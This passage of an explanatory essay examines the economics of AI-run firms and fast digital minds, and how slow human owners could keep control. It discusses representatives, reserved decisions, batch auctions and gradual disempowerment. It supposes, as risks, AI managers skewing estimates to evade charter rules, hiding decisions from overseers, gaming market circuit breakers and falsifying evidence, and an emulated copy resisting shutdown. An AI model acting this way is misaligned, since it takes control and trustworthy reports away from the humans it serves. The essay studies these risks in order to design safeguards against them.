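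That seems right for old objects, but land and energy are also necessities. If AI systems came to want the land that grows people's food, its rent could rise faster than the income of people with a falling share. A family that owned its land and didn't sell it would be protected, but a family that rented could become poorer even as the economy boomed. Trammell and Patel estimate that at most about 5 per cent of world income now goes to natural resources, and they think this share may stay low for a long time. But they expect it eventually to approach 100 per cent, once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. The human share of wealth would matter most at that stage, because growth could no longer make up for shortages.

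Political influence depends on a person's share of wealth almost from the start. If the shareholder spends a million dollars on lobbying to keep a valley free of mines, and her opponents spend a billion, it doesn't help her that a million dollars was once a lot of money. Rich owners can also threaten to invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel estimate that at a 5 per cent return, an investor who moves all new investment from one country to another takes about a decade to have twice as much capital in the second as in the first. If capital doubled monthly, she would have three times as much in the second country after one month, which would make it much harder for a government of human voters to tax her.

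Trammell and Patel are still fairly hopeful about democracy. They argue that even when nobody needs people to produce anything, people can have real power through their ability to destroy things. This might give ordinary people enough leverage to keep a say in how laws are written. The threat of destruction would be an uncomfortable basis for politics, and it could fail against AI systems that were good at preventing sabotage.

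## What counts as consumption, and on whose clock

Even with a tiny share of a vast economy, the battery shareholder might consume more than anyone alive today. It is harder to say how much everyone else in her economy consumes. AI systems make nearly all the purchases there, mostly of electricity and computing time, and whether those purchases count as consumption depends on what the AI systems are.

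### How national accounts sort spending

Government statisticians sort an economy's output by how buyers use it. *Intermediate inputs* are things a firm uses up while making something else, such as the flour in a baker's bread. *Investment* is spending on things that help production for years, such as ovens and software. *Final consumption* covers what households buy to meet their own needs and wants, plus what governments and charities provide for them. GDP is final consumption plus investment plus exports, minus imports. It leaves out intermediate inputs because the price of the bread already includes the flour.

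Whether a purchase counts as consumption depends on the buyer. A bag of flour is an input if a bakery buys it and consumption if a household does. Under the international rules, a company can use things up in production but cannot be their final consumer. Only people can be final consumers, either directly or through the governments and charities that serve them.

Suppose the battery company sells $3,000 of batteries to households in a day, and its only cost is $1,000 of computing time to run an AI manager. There are at least three ways to describe that $1,000.

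- **A firm's input.** The company buys the computing time from a data centre, as a baker buys flour. GDP is $3,000, the value of the batteries.
- **The manager's upkeep.** The company pays the manager a wage of $1,000, and the manager buys the same computing time to keep itself running. If the manager counts as a household, this is final consumption, like a worker's food, and GDP is $4,000.
- **The manager's own ends.** The manager spends its wage on computing time for a mathematical problem that interests it and is no use to the company. This is also final consumption if the manager counts as a household.

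GDP rises by a third from the input case to the upkeep case, although the same machines do the same work. GDP is the same whether the spending is for upkeep or for the manager's own ends, because statisticians don't ask why a household buys something. Train tickets to the office and to the beach both count as consumption. Nordhaus and the economist James Tobin objected to this in 1972 and left commuting costs out of their measure of welfare.

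Economic historians have faced the same choice about human beings. Stanley Engerman compared incomes in the American North and South in 1860. When he counted slaves as people, income per head was $103 in the South and $141 in the North. When he treated slaves as intermediate goods and subtracted their upkeep, income per free Southerner was $150. The South therefore looks poorer or richer than the North depending on whether slaves count as members of the economy.

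### An economy that runs without people

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018) drops the assumption that only people consume. In textbook models, humans are agents who absorb consumption spending and supply labour, while machines are objects that absorb investment spending and supply capital services. Korinek treats both as *entities* that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and supply work in return. In the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he says that a "human-centric mindset" hides how much influence machines already have. People consume food and machines absorb electricity, he says, "but the basic economic function is the same."

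Each type of entity follows the rule

N′ = G(x) × N,

where N is how many there are now, N′ is how many there will be next period, and x is how much each absorbs. At the subsistence level, G(x) is one and numbers stay constant. An economist can describe an entity as maximising its satisfaction or its growth, and the mathematics comes out the same. Whatever the economy produces goes either to humans or to machines.

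In a numerical version of Korinek's simplest case, land is fixed, people and machines do the same work equally well, and yearly output is ten times the square root of the number of workers. A person needs one unit of output a year to survive, and a machine needs a quarter of a unit.

| Population that can sustain itself | Yearly output |
|---|---|
| 100 people and no machines | 100 |
| 133 people and 267 machines | 200 |
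| 1,600 machines and no people | 400 |

The middle row shows the most people this economy can support. Up to that point, each extra machine produces more than it needs, which adds to the surplus people live on. Adding more machines after that shrinks the surplus. If each machine needed more than half a unit, people would be best off with no machines.

The last row is Korinek's machine-only economy. He argues that, contrary to common belief, an economy doesn't need humans to buy its products, since a machine that needs electricity and can pay for it is also a customer. His model shows that such an economy is feasible but gives little indication of whether one would arise.

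Statisticians would have trouble classifying the machines in that economy. If they count the machines as capital, all 400 units go to replacing wear and tear, and the net product is zero. If they count them as households, the machines consume 400 units, four times as much as the people in the first row. Gross output alone would be misleading, because it is highest after all the people have died.

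In Korinek's model, human wages and numbers fall towards zero as machines keep getting more productive, unless at least one of three conditions holds: AI systems have no property rights, so people keep the whole surplus; AI systems have no use for the land and energy that people need; or AI systems depend on something that only human labour can provide. The shareholder in an economy run by AI systems can't count on the third condition, and competition for land and energy would threaten the second.

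### Growth for nobody

Economists care about a company's profits because people eventually receive and spend them. This reasoning fails if AI systems own capital and have goals of their own. What they spend on those goals should probably count as consumption, even if no human benefits.

An economy could also grow without serving anyone's goals. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, imagines a company that makes mining robots from steel and another that uses those robots to produce steel. If each buys the other's output, they could fill the universe with steel and robots even though nobody wants either.

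Alexander gives good reasons to doubt that this would happen on a large scale. The first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve some human demand. Ownership should also trace back to humans, since they must have put up the first money. Nobody has a reason to finance a closed loop, so one would have to form by accident.

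His argument explains why people wouldn't start such a loop better than it explains why an existing one would stop. A steel company that began by supplying car makers can survive on orders from robot makers after people stop buying cars. Alexander also worries about long supply chains, in which each company wants something slightly different from what its customer wants. If each step lost one per cent of the original purpose that still remained, about 37 per cent would be left after a hundred steps.

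Human owners could still break the loop by taking out the profits and spending them on something else. The loop serves nobody only if it has no owners, its managers ignore the owners, or the owners reinvest everything forever. A family trust that never paid out could have much the same effect as a company without owners.

People might also create a consumer on purpose. In Alexander's example, a philanthropist endows an automated charity with a fixed preference for mathematical research. If the charity held 0.1 per cent of the money, about 0.1 per cent of the economy would serve mathematics and the rest could still serve people. Alexander pictures the very rich ordering glacier water from Pluto, though a few billion people might still struggle to use that much output.

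### Who counts as a consumer

One possible rule is that the consumer is whoever legally owns the money. This is easy to apply, but if a court freed an AI system, its electricity would change from an input into consumption that day, although nothing else about the system had changed. The rule would also make a company without owners a consumer whenever it bought a plant for its lobby, and it would count none of what a baby uses as the baby's consumption, because babies own nothing.

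Another rule is that a consumer is any being with preferences. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that designers could create a mind whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. That mind would count as a consumer and be fully satisfied without ever buying anything. If having preferences only means behaving as though one had them, even a thermostat might count, and the electricity it used would be consumption.

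Consciousness is a better criterion for who counts as a consumer if the reason for measuring consumption is to find out how well anyone's life is going. But statisticians count a dairy cow's feed as an input to milk, even though she is very probably conscious. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI systems. Korinek notes that an entity can absorb resources without being conscious. If an AI owner that wasn't conscious outbid the shareholder for a valley, a statistician who ignored its spending couldn't explain why the valley had become so expensive.

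In everyday use, a consumer is someone for whose sake others produce things. By this definition, the steel-and-robot loop has no consumers, which seems right. The definition works less well for an AI owner whose ultimate goal is as many factories as possible. Each new factory would be investment, because it produces things, and also consumption, because it is what the owner wanted. The definition also makes a farmer's breakfast partly an input if he eats it mainly to have the strength to plough.

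Who counts as a consumer depends on what an economist wants to find out. To predict prices, she has to include everyone with money to spend, conscious or not. To measure welfare, she has to include only those who can be well or badly off. To find out whom the economy serves, she has to include those whose wishes would change what it produces. An AI owner could count for the first and third purposes without having any welfare, and a human ward could be contented even if her wishes had no effect on production.

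### Income per machine year

Even if everyone agreed that AI systems could consume, they would still have to agree on whose time to measure consumption in. Hanson estimates that the cost of running a mind is roughly proportional to its speed, so a mind running twice as fast would cost about twice as much per calendar year but about the same per subjective year. Shulman and Bostrom adopt this estimate for moderate speeds, though they expect each further increase in speed to cost more as hardware nears its physical limits.

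Suppose a human and a human-speed AI system both live on $10,000 a year. A mind at s = 1,000 then needs $10 million per calendar year to have the same $10,000 per machine year, so it looks rich only when its consumption is measured in calendar time.

Measured inequality can therefore depend heavily on the choice of clock. If 999 people and one such mind make up an economy, the mind receives half of all income per calendar year, and the Gini coefficient is 0.50. If statisticians instead divide each income by the number of years its owner experiences in that time, everyone has $10,000 per experienced year and the coefficient is zero.

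The calendar measure of inequality depends on how hardware is divided among minds, even when the total amount of thinking stays the same. If the owner of the fast mind's hardware used it to run 1,000 human-speed minds instead, each would have an income of $10,000 per calendar year, and measured inequality would vanish. If the statistics are meant to show who lives in comfort, measuring income per machine year seems more sensible.

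For other purposes, the calendar measure is right. The fast mind can spend its $10 million on a political campaign or a piece of land this month, while a thousand slow minds would first have to agree on what to buy. The people bidding against the fast mind will care only about how much money it has. It would have to slow down or stop thinking to free most of that money, but a mind without urgent work might gladly do so.

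### Prices for minds at different speeds

To compare living standards over time, statisticians track the cost of a typical basket of purchases. A human basket contains food, housing and haircuts, while an AI system's basket contains mostly hardware and electricity. Korinek argues that the machine basket gets cheaper faster because it takes less human labour to produce. Economic growth and real interest rates are therefore higher when measured in what machines buy. According to an undated article from the Darden School of Business, he estimated that the machine part of the economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade, while the human part had almost stagnated.

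Korinek measures both by the calendar, and a difference in speed can reverse the comparison. Suppose everyone's spending rises by 10 per cent in a calendar year, while human prices rise by 5 per cent and machine prices fall by 30 per cent. Human living standards then rise by about 5 per cent and the machine's by 57 per cent. But if the machine runs at s = 1,000, it experiences a thousand years in that time, so by its own clock its living standards barely rise, at an average of less than 0.05 per cent a year.

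The relative prices of goods also change for the fast mind. If it rents a painting for $1,000 per calendar year, it pays only $1 per machine year, but it pays as much for computing time per year of thought as a slow AI system does. A two-hour concert by human musicians would last 83 machine days, which the mind might find too long.

Physical goods are worth less when the buyer has to wait for them. Economists already treat an umbrella today and the same umbrella tomorrow as different goods, since only one will keep off today's rain. When the shareholder orders a replacement part with one-day delivery, she barely notices the wait. Her manager waits 2.7 machine years, in which it may redesign the equipment so that it no longer needs the part. Paying extra for delivery tomorrow instead of in a week saves her six days but saves the manager more than 16 machine years, so the two could pay the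 same courier the same price for very different services.

The manager could switch itself off until the part arrived, and then the delivery would seem instant. Statisticians who counted machine years would have to leave out the time it spent switched off. But its rivals would get 2.7 machine years ahead while it was off, so a busy manager might prefer to stay on.

Economists face a milder version of these problems when they compare living standards between countries. They can look up the prices of rice and bus rides in both Britain and India, then calculate how far a pound goes in each. There may be too few goods that mean the same thing to people and to very fast minds for a similar calculation. A single number for real income would depend mostly on which basket of goods and which clock the statistician picked.

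### Whether a fast mind gets more from an hour

A mind running at s = 1,000 does about six weeks of thinking in an hour. Would an hour of pain be as bad for that mind as six weeks of pain for a human? Shulman and Bostrom think a mind's own time is the correct measure of how much it gains from a longer life.

Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher, disputes this in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023; revised version published in *Noûs*, November 2025). He argues that nobody has explained what felt duration is in a way that makes it matter for welfare. It has to be more than a belief about how much time has passed, because someone who suffers for six minutes is no better off for believing it was five.

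One theory holds that how long an experience feels depends on how fast a person's thoughts run compared with events around her. This fits reports from accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the few seconds before the car stopped felt like five minutes. Mogensen accepts that faster thinking could make pain more intense, perhaps by changing where attention goes, but he denies that a pain of fixed intensity is worse merely because more thoughts pass alongside it. He adds that there may be no common unit for amounts of thought in very different minds, so comparing them could be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

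On a rival theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and more frames make a period feel longer. Some animals see faster than people. A flickering light looks steady to humans at about 60 flashes a second, but the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can still see the flicker at well over 100. Mogensen considers two reasons why more frames might make pain worse.

A mind with more frames could notice changes that a mind with fewer would blur together. Suppose that the badness of pain is the square of its intensity, and a pain switches rapidly between intensities of 2 and 8, spending equal time at each. Its average badness is (4 + 64)/2 = 34 for a mind that notices each change, and 5² = 25 for a mind that blurs them into a steady 5. But this gives no reason to think that more frames make a steady pain worse.

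Frames might also have gaps of unconsciousness between them. If a moment of experience lasts x milliseconds and the gap lasts y, then packing in extra moments can make the pain at most

1 + y/x

times as bad, because after that no gaps remain. Moments and gaps of equal length would allow it to double. For a pain to become a thousand times as bad, people would have to be unconscious for 99.9 per cent of what they think of as their waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time, so felt duration would still not matter in itself.

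### The case for a mind's own time

The strongest intuition on the other side comes from simulated lives. Mogensen describes scientists who record all of a woman's brain activity from birth to death, then simulate her life several times, once in under an hour and once over decades. If each simulation is conscious and has the same experiences, it seems odd to say that the slow one contains far more happiness.

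Mogensen replies that calling the two lives indistinguishable assumes what it is meant to prove. Comparing them moment by moment requires deciding which moments correspond. The lives look identical if moments are matched by felt time, but very different if they are matched by the clock. Allowing any match at all has absurd results. Suppose a mind with almost no memory could feel the same steady pain for either one second or two. Every moment of one experience would match some moment of the other, so the two would count as indistinguishable, even though two seconds of pain seem worse than one.

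This is a good reply to the argument from indistinguishability, but it doesn't rule out another argument. If the mind runs on a computer at a fixed speed, two seconds of pain take twice as many operations as one. The example therefore doesn't show that clock time matters when the number of operations stays the same, as in Simone's simulations. Mogensen replies that a list of operations doesn't specify how long they take, and that a complete theory of experience may need to include their timing.

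*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to Mogensen at length. It asks the reader to imagine waking up in an arcade and learning that her whole life was a game lasting a few minutes. Few people would accept that all their joys and sufferings therefore counted for only a few minutes' worth. The thesis admits that it is hard to explain why this feels so different from waking up with false memories of a long life.

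Its main proposal is to measure welfare against the person who has it. If E(t) is how well she feels at clock time t, the usual total is

∫E(t) dt.

The thesis replaces this with

∫E(t)T′(t) dt,

where T′(t) is how fast her mind is running. At s = 1,000, T′ is 1,000, so an hour of pain counts a thousand times as much as an hour of equally intense pain at human speed. The thesis compares experience with other things that happen in a brain. If the whole brain ran twice as fast, it would fire twice as many neurons in an hour, and nobody would say that it had fired the same number. Experience might add up in the same way.

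Mogensen objects, the thesis reports, that people may be their feelings at least as much as their thoughts. If so, how fast a person thinks need not indicate how much of a person there is to feel something. The author accepts that this may be true but says the answer still seems incomplete. Mogensen himself finds the opposing intuition hard to dismiss, and he gives some credence to the view that neither kind of duration matters in itself.

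The arcade example is persuasive partly because a life contains more than sensations. Someone who made five friends and wrote two books in the game did so whichever clock measures her time. A fast mind could therefore get much more from a calendar hour through friendships and achievements, even if Mogensen is right about pain.

### What the clock implies for sharing resources

If a mind at human speed costs $10,000 a year, $10 million can pay for any of the following for one calendar year.

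| Minds | Speed factor of each | Total experience by the calendar | Total experience by the minds' own clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 year | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 years | 1,000 years |

If a mind's own time is what counts, speed makes no difference to how much experience a dollar buys. A fast mind then has a strong claim to resources, but no stronger than the combined claim of the slow minds that could use the same hardware. If clock time counts instead, speed wastes money, and anyone who wanted to create as much happiness as possible would run huge numbers of minds as slowly as the hardware allowed, unless slowing them down also dulled their feelings. It seems strange that slowing a simulation could make the same thoughts and pleasures worth a thousand times more. That counts against using clock time alone, though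 Mogensen does not claim to have proved that clock time is the right measure.

Choosing either clock wouldn't protect the human share of resources, because speed is only one reason AI minds might benefit more than people from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds might need far less to live on, feel more intense pleasure, or have preferences that are easy to satisfy. They could also copy themselves quickly. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life, even if every mind ran at human speed.

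Speed also makes it easier for one mind to benefit from being rich. A digital mind could buy more years of thought by renting more hardware, whereas a person who already has enough food, a good house and good doctors can't buy another thousand years of life. This matters even to people who see no value in creating new minds, because the benefits would go to an existing mind.

On a simple utilitarian view, which aims only at the greatest total well-being, people should give everything to super-beneficiaries once they exist. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much more moderate principles could also leave humans with too little to live on. Suppose a government divides $100 trillion a year equally among ten billion people, who get $10,000 each. If 990 billion digital minds join the scheme, everyone gets $100. That might be plenty for the digital minds, but the humans who depended on the payments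 would starve. Dividing the money according to who would benefit most could leave humans with even less.

People who fear this result might refuse to create such minds. If the minds already existed, people could argue that they owed more to each other than to outsiders, much as governments now spend more on their own citizens than on foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that similar arguments have excused terrible treatment of other humans and animals. They also note that an AI assistant may be closer to the person it works for than a stranger on another continent is.

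Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. By utilitarian standards, this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. If AI systems had made the world a million times richer, humans would have a hundred times as much as the whole world has today. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary people might find this at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, and that the harder problem is to stop either side from breaking the agreement later.

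Much would depend on which resources made up the human share. If people received 0.01 per cent of the Earth's land, they would have to fit into an area about the size of Northern Ireland. But the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a share of 0.01 per cent of the Sun's energy could leave people the whole planet and much more.

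## Arrangements for keeping slow principals in charge

A share of the Earth's land or the Sun's light is of limited use to people who can't get AI systems to do what they want with it. To stay in charge, the battery company's shareholder could write instructions in advance, appoint a fast representative, keep some decisions for herself, trade in slower markets, or become faster. Some of these options make the company wait for her, while the rest require her to trust something that acts without waiting for her.

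### What it costs to wait

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any AI system suddenly seizing power. People control all three partly through votes and purchases, and partly because all three need people to run. As AI replaces human work, both kinds of control weaken. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to companies that don't, so owners might give up control even if none of them wanted to.

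The size of this penalty depends on how fast wealth grows. If wealth doubles every D days and a company stops for t days while an equal rival carries on, the company ends up with

2^(−t/D)

of what the rival has.

| How long the company stops | Left, compared with the rival, if wealth doubles monthly | If wealth doubles every 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 day | 98% | 99.99% |
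| 1 week | 85% | 99.9% |
| 1 week in every month, for a year | 15% | 99% |

At today's growth rates, a company loses little by waiting a week for its owner. If wealth doubles monthly, the same wait leaves it with 15 per cent less than it would have had, and a company that regularly waits would soon become insignificant.

The table assumes that the whole company stops. If only a tenth of the business has to wait for the shareholder's answer, a week's wait sets the company back about 1.6 per cent. The setback also depends on the rival carrying on. If every company waits a week, they all reach the same size a week later and none falls behind. A rule that binds everyone therefore sets each owner back much less than a rule she adopts alone.

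### Instructions fixed in advance

Managers can consult written instructions at any time, without waiting for the owners to reply. Shareholders could put the instructions in the company's charter, or an owner could put them in a trust deed, and an auditor could later compare the managers' conduct with the text. The owners would still decide what the company is for, but they would have no say in anything they hadn't thought of.

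When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with instructions that ran for 200 years. The cities were to lend the money at 5 per cent interest to young married tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship. Factories later made apprenticeships rare, so the cities ran short of eligible borrowers and had to find other uses for the money. The funds still did fairly well, and by 1990 Boston's held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. But their trustees had decades to notice the problem and adapt, whereas managers at s = 1,000 would get through 200 machine years in 73 days.

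More detailed instructions might make things worse. Brunnermeier argues that a finely tuned rule gives a cleverer party more to exploit, so authorities who don't understand the AI systems they face should prefer strict, blunt rules. He admits that this is a retreat. He is writing about central banks, but the shareholder has a similar problem. Suppose the company's charter forbids mining in a valley unless the lithium is worth at least twice what it would cost to restore the land. The managers would produce both estimates, so they could skew them to allow mining. A flat ban would be much harder to get round, but it would also stop the managers from mining the valley if they found a harmless new way to extract the lithium.

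He also discusses AI systems that treat their instructions as incomplete evidence of what people want, which gives them a reason to defer to their principals. Suppose an AI manager thinks a deal has a 60 per cent chance of benefiting the owner by $10 million and a 40 per cent chance of harming her by the same amount, depending on what she cares about. If the manager goes ahead without asking, she gains $2 million on average. If it asks first and she knows what she cares about, she can refuse a harmful deal, so she gains $6 million on average. The manager should ask unless the delay would cost her more than $4 million.

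When the economy grows faster, more is lost while an AI manager waits for its human principal to answer, so a well-meaning manager would ask her less often. It would also ask less often if it became confident that it knew her wishes or decided that she was a poor judge of them.

### A representative that keeps up

An AI representative as fast as the managers could read every decision and object in time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could speak for people and still keep up with the competition. The law could impose fiduciary duties, such as the duty of loyalty that a human agent owes a principal. Software can't currently owe legal duties, so these would have to fall on the company that supplied the representative.

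The representative would let the owner exercise most of a principal's powers indirectly. She would say what she wanted, and the representative would judge the managers' work and tell her when to dismiss them. But she couldn't follow the representative's work any better than the managers'.

She could reduce the risk by allowing the representative only to block decisions or refer them to her, so that it couldn't spend her money. It could still cause harm by blocking good decisions, or by letting bad ones through in return for something it wanted. If it came from the managers' own supplier, it might also miss the same things they did.

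A chain of intermediaries, each slower than the one before, would reduce the difference in speed at each step. Suppose the manager at s = 1,000 makes 86,400 decisions a day and refers the most doubtful tenth to a representative at s = 100. That representative refers a tenth of those to another at s = 10, which refers a tenth of what it receives to the owner. She gets about 86 questions a day, within the 100 she can handle. Each mind in the chain has about 17 minutes of its own time per question. If the cost of hardware is proportional to speed, the two representatives add only 11 per cent to the cost of running the manager.

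The owner would also find the slowest representative easier to deal with. It would live through ten machine years between her annual reviews instead of a thousand, so it would have less time to drift from her instructions. If she paused for ten seconds in a conversation, it would have less than two minutes to plan its next remark.

She would still see only one decision in a thousand, and three AI systems would have chosen which one. If each of them wrongly held back a tenth of the questions she would have wanted to see, 73 per cent of those questions would reach her. A dishonest manager would not refer the decisions it wanted to hide, so the representatives would also have to pick some decisions at random. A question that took her 17 minutes to answer would keep the manager waiting for nearly 12 machine days.

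### Decisions kept for humans

The owner might do better to delegate routine decisions and keep the large, rare or irreversible ones. Shareholders in American companies already vote on most mergers, but not on what the company pays for steel. Under this arrangement, the owner keeps the part of ownership that a slow person can still exercise, and she might have to answer only a few questions a year.

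The cost of waiting can help her choose which decisions to reserve for herself. Suppose the company has to stop completely while she considers a plan that might ruin it. If wealth doubles monthly, a week's review is worth the lost growth on average only if it lowers the chance of ruin by more than 15 percentage points. A one-day review has to lower it by just over two. She would therefore want to prepare in advance so that she could make such decisions in a day.

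Designers of payment systems for AI agents have already had to decide when a person must approve a purchase. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, a customer who is present signs for the particular items in her basket. A customer who will be away can sign instructions beforehand, with limits such as a maximum price, and the agent can then buy without asking her again. This counts as approval legally and technically, but, as with other standing instructions, she gives it before she knows the circumstances in which the agent will act.

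Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened limits on fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, provided that those people can contest the decisions and get a human to intervene. This may be enough when a decision can be reversed, such as a bank's wrongful refusal of a loan, but it wouldn't help the owner of a valley that a company had already mined.

In finance, regulators could require a human to authorise transactions above a certain size. Brunnermeier thinks this would make someone liable for what an AI trader does, but that the threshold would be hard to set. If it is too high, the AI system acts unchecked when the stakes are greatest, and if it is too low, people approve everything without thinking. A person who can't understand a transaction approves it blindly at any threshold, so the requirement would make that person liable without giving anyone control.

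Kulveit and colleagues treat compulsory oversight as a stopgap because companies have an incentive to get round it. A company might do so without breaking the rule. Suppose its managers sign 10,000 small contracts, each of which the company could cancel within a month. None is large or irreversible, so none goes to the shareholders, but together they might leave the company unable to operate without one supplier's AI systems. To catch this, shareholders would have to reserve for themselves decisions about totals as well as single events. For example, they could require a human vote before any supplier runs more than a quarter of the company.

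### Markets slow enough for people

An owner's right to sell is worth less if faster traders always get better terms. On most exchanges, computers process orders one at a time as they arrive. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) reports that all 13 US stock exchanges worked this way in 2020.

Suppose a dealer is offering 100 shares at $50 when public news makes them worth $51. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer, and ten trading firms try to accept it. Whoever's message arrives first wins, so the dealer will probably lose $100. Dealers protect themselves by charging ordinary investors more, while trading firms spend heavily on speed. In 2010, one company finished a cable between New York and Chicago that cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, at an estimated cost of $300 million.

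*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges hold *frequent batch auctions* instead. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them at a single price. The dealer would usually have time to withdraw. If not, the ten firms would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards $51.

Cramton and colleagues found that years of competition had not made these easy profits smaller or rarer, but firms had to be faster to get them. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a price gap between two securities that track the S&P 500 fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the profit from each gap stayed about the same. In a laboratory market where participants could pay for faster connections, they spent less on speed under batch auctions, and trading costs were also lower.

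A tenth of a second is enough to stop a race between machines, but it is too short for a human to do much. The exchange might have to hold only one auction a day for the shareholder to take part herself. She would then no longer lose money just because she reacted slowly, but other bidders would still have 2.7 machine years between auctions to work out what the company was worth. Their advantage matters less if she only wants to sell at the going price, since fast bidders would compete for her shares and she would get the same price as every other seller.

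Traders who wanted to act sooner would have a reason to go elsewhere. Mark Hemsley, who ran the exchange BATS Chi-X Europe, raised a related objection, telling Markets Media it was unclear how an exchange with batch auctions would work alongside exchanges that traded continuously. On a strict view, every exchange would have to hold its auctions at exactly the same moment. Budish replied that an exchange need only remove the advantage of speed on its own market. His reply seems right about the dealer's problem, but it doesn't explain why fast traders would choose the slower exchange.

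Brunnermeier proposes two separate markets, one for slow, simple orders and one for fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast market failed, people could still trade in the slow one. Trading would be less efficient in normal times because each market would have fewer buyers and sellers, but some humans would stay in practice as traders.

He argues for this partly because he doubts that emergency stops would be reliable. Circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, helped in the Flash Crash. But AI traders that understood such a rule better than the people who wrote it might trigger a halt to freeze a rival, or position themselves to profit when trading resumed. Other traders might rush to sell before the halt, which would push the price towards the level that triggers it.

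A kill switch that turned off all AI trading could do more damage. Suppose a fund has bought $100 million of shares and is selling futures to protect itself against a fall in their price. If the switch stops it after $60 million of sales, it has $40 million of shares it can't protect. Lenders may demand cash from it just as most buyers disappear. Brunnermeier thinks society might eventually depend on AI trading too heavily to turn it off. He makes a similar point about payments. During the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, card payments failed and only cash worked, but there isn't nearly enough cash in use to replace electronic payments.

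A separate human market would make the threat to use the switch more believable, since essential trading could move there. But a market that normally handled one per cent of trade might be overwhelmed if it suddenly had to handle all of it. People would also need a reason to use the slow market when the fast one offered better prices, or the slow one would be empty when they needed it. Regulators might have to require pension funds, for instance, to do part of their trading there.

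### Speeding up the owners

If the shareholder thought as fast as her managers, they wouldn't have to wait for her. Nobody knows how to make a living brain think even twice as fast, so she would probably have to be emulated. A copy of her mind running at s = 1,000 could give instructions, review decisions and dismiss managers in good time. It might still struggle to understand managers much cleverer than a human.

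It is less clear that the copy would be the same owner. If the original woman survives the scan, there are two people and one set of shares. After a calendar month, the copy has lived through 83 years. It may have different friends and politics, and may no longer care about the valley she wanted to protect. It would then be another representative, though one with unusually good knowledge of what she used to want.

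If the scan kills her, nobody else can claim to be her, but the law would still have to decide what the copy is. A court might recognise it as her or as her heir, or it might treat the copy as software belonging to her estate, in which case her cousins could inherit it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that psychological connection, through things like memories and intentions, matters in survival rather than strict identity, and that this connection comes in degrees. On this view, the copy begins almost as closely connected to the woman as she is to herself an hour later, and the connection then weakens at machine speed. She could therefore use copies briefly, for example by giving one 90 seconds, or 25 machine hours, to study a contract and report back. The copy would hardly have changed in that time, but it might not want her to switch it off afterwards,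 and it would have a strong claim to be heard.

Cost would also limit who could do this, since running a mind at s = 1,000 might cost $10 million a year. In Hanson's scenario, most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand very productive people, and almost everyone else stays slow. Emulation might keep a few rich or talented humans in charge but do little for everyone else.

### Whether owners could still change course together

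Human owners may not have to keep track of every decision if they can see when the results are bad and can change the system. Shareholders today rarely know what their companies are doing, yet companies mostly serve them fairly well. If AI-run companies built mines everywhere while people went hungry, politicians could win elections by promising to stop them. Owners and voters could then impose limits on every company at once, so companies that waited for human decisions would fall behind their competitors much less. This assumes that AI systems don't falsify the evidence and that people still own the companies, which depends partly on whether the law lets AI systems own property.

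Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism of gradual scenarios: Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the risks but none that slows them, and their society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would react before the most advanced systems arrived. Just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, people who expect to lose control to AI might cause a sudden political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*.

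The criticism gives good reason to expect a fight over human control, but less reason to expect that people would win it. People who all act to protect themselves can still end up worse off, as most do in a bank run. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new weapon opens a door and people decide whether to go through. But governments have often adopted new weapons because they expected their rivals to, which is close to the problem that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

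Owners might also fail to notice a problem in time. Even many chief executives don't know most of what goes on in their companies. The owners' information would come largely from AI systems, and the harm might build up without any single alarming event. Obvious harm doesn't guarantee action either. Governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change for decades, but their joint response has been slow. An executive who sees her company doing damage can stop it, but competitors may take over that business.

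Speed makes all of this harder, because the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in the year a legislature might take to pass a law. People would have a better chance of staying in charge if they agreed on limits early, while they still owned most of the wealth and ran the courts. They could also agree in advance on what would trigger a pause for every company, so that nobody had to organise one during a crisis.

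Such an agreement would need prompt enforcement. Suppose 100 equal companies agree to stop for a week every month so that their owners can review their work, and one secretly keeps going. If a company that never pauses doubles its wealth every month, the cheat's share of the group's wealth rises from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent after one year and 76 per cent after three. The others could detect this without understanding the cheat's plans, since by the end of the first year it would be nearly seven times as large as any of them. They would have to act soon afterwards, while together they were still much larger than the cheat.
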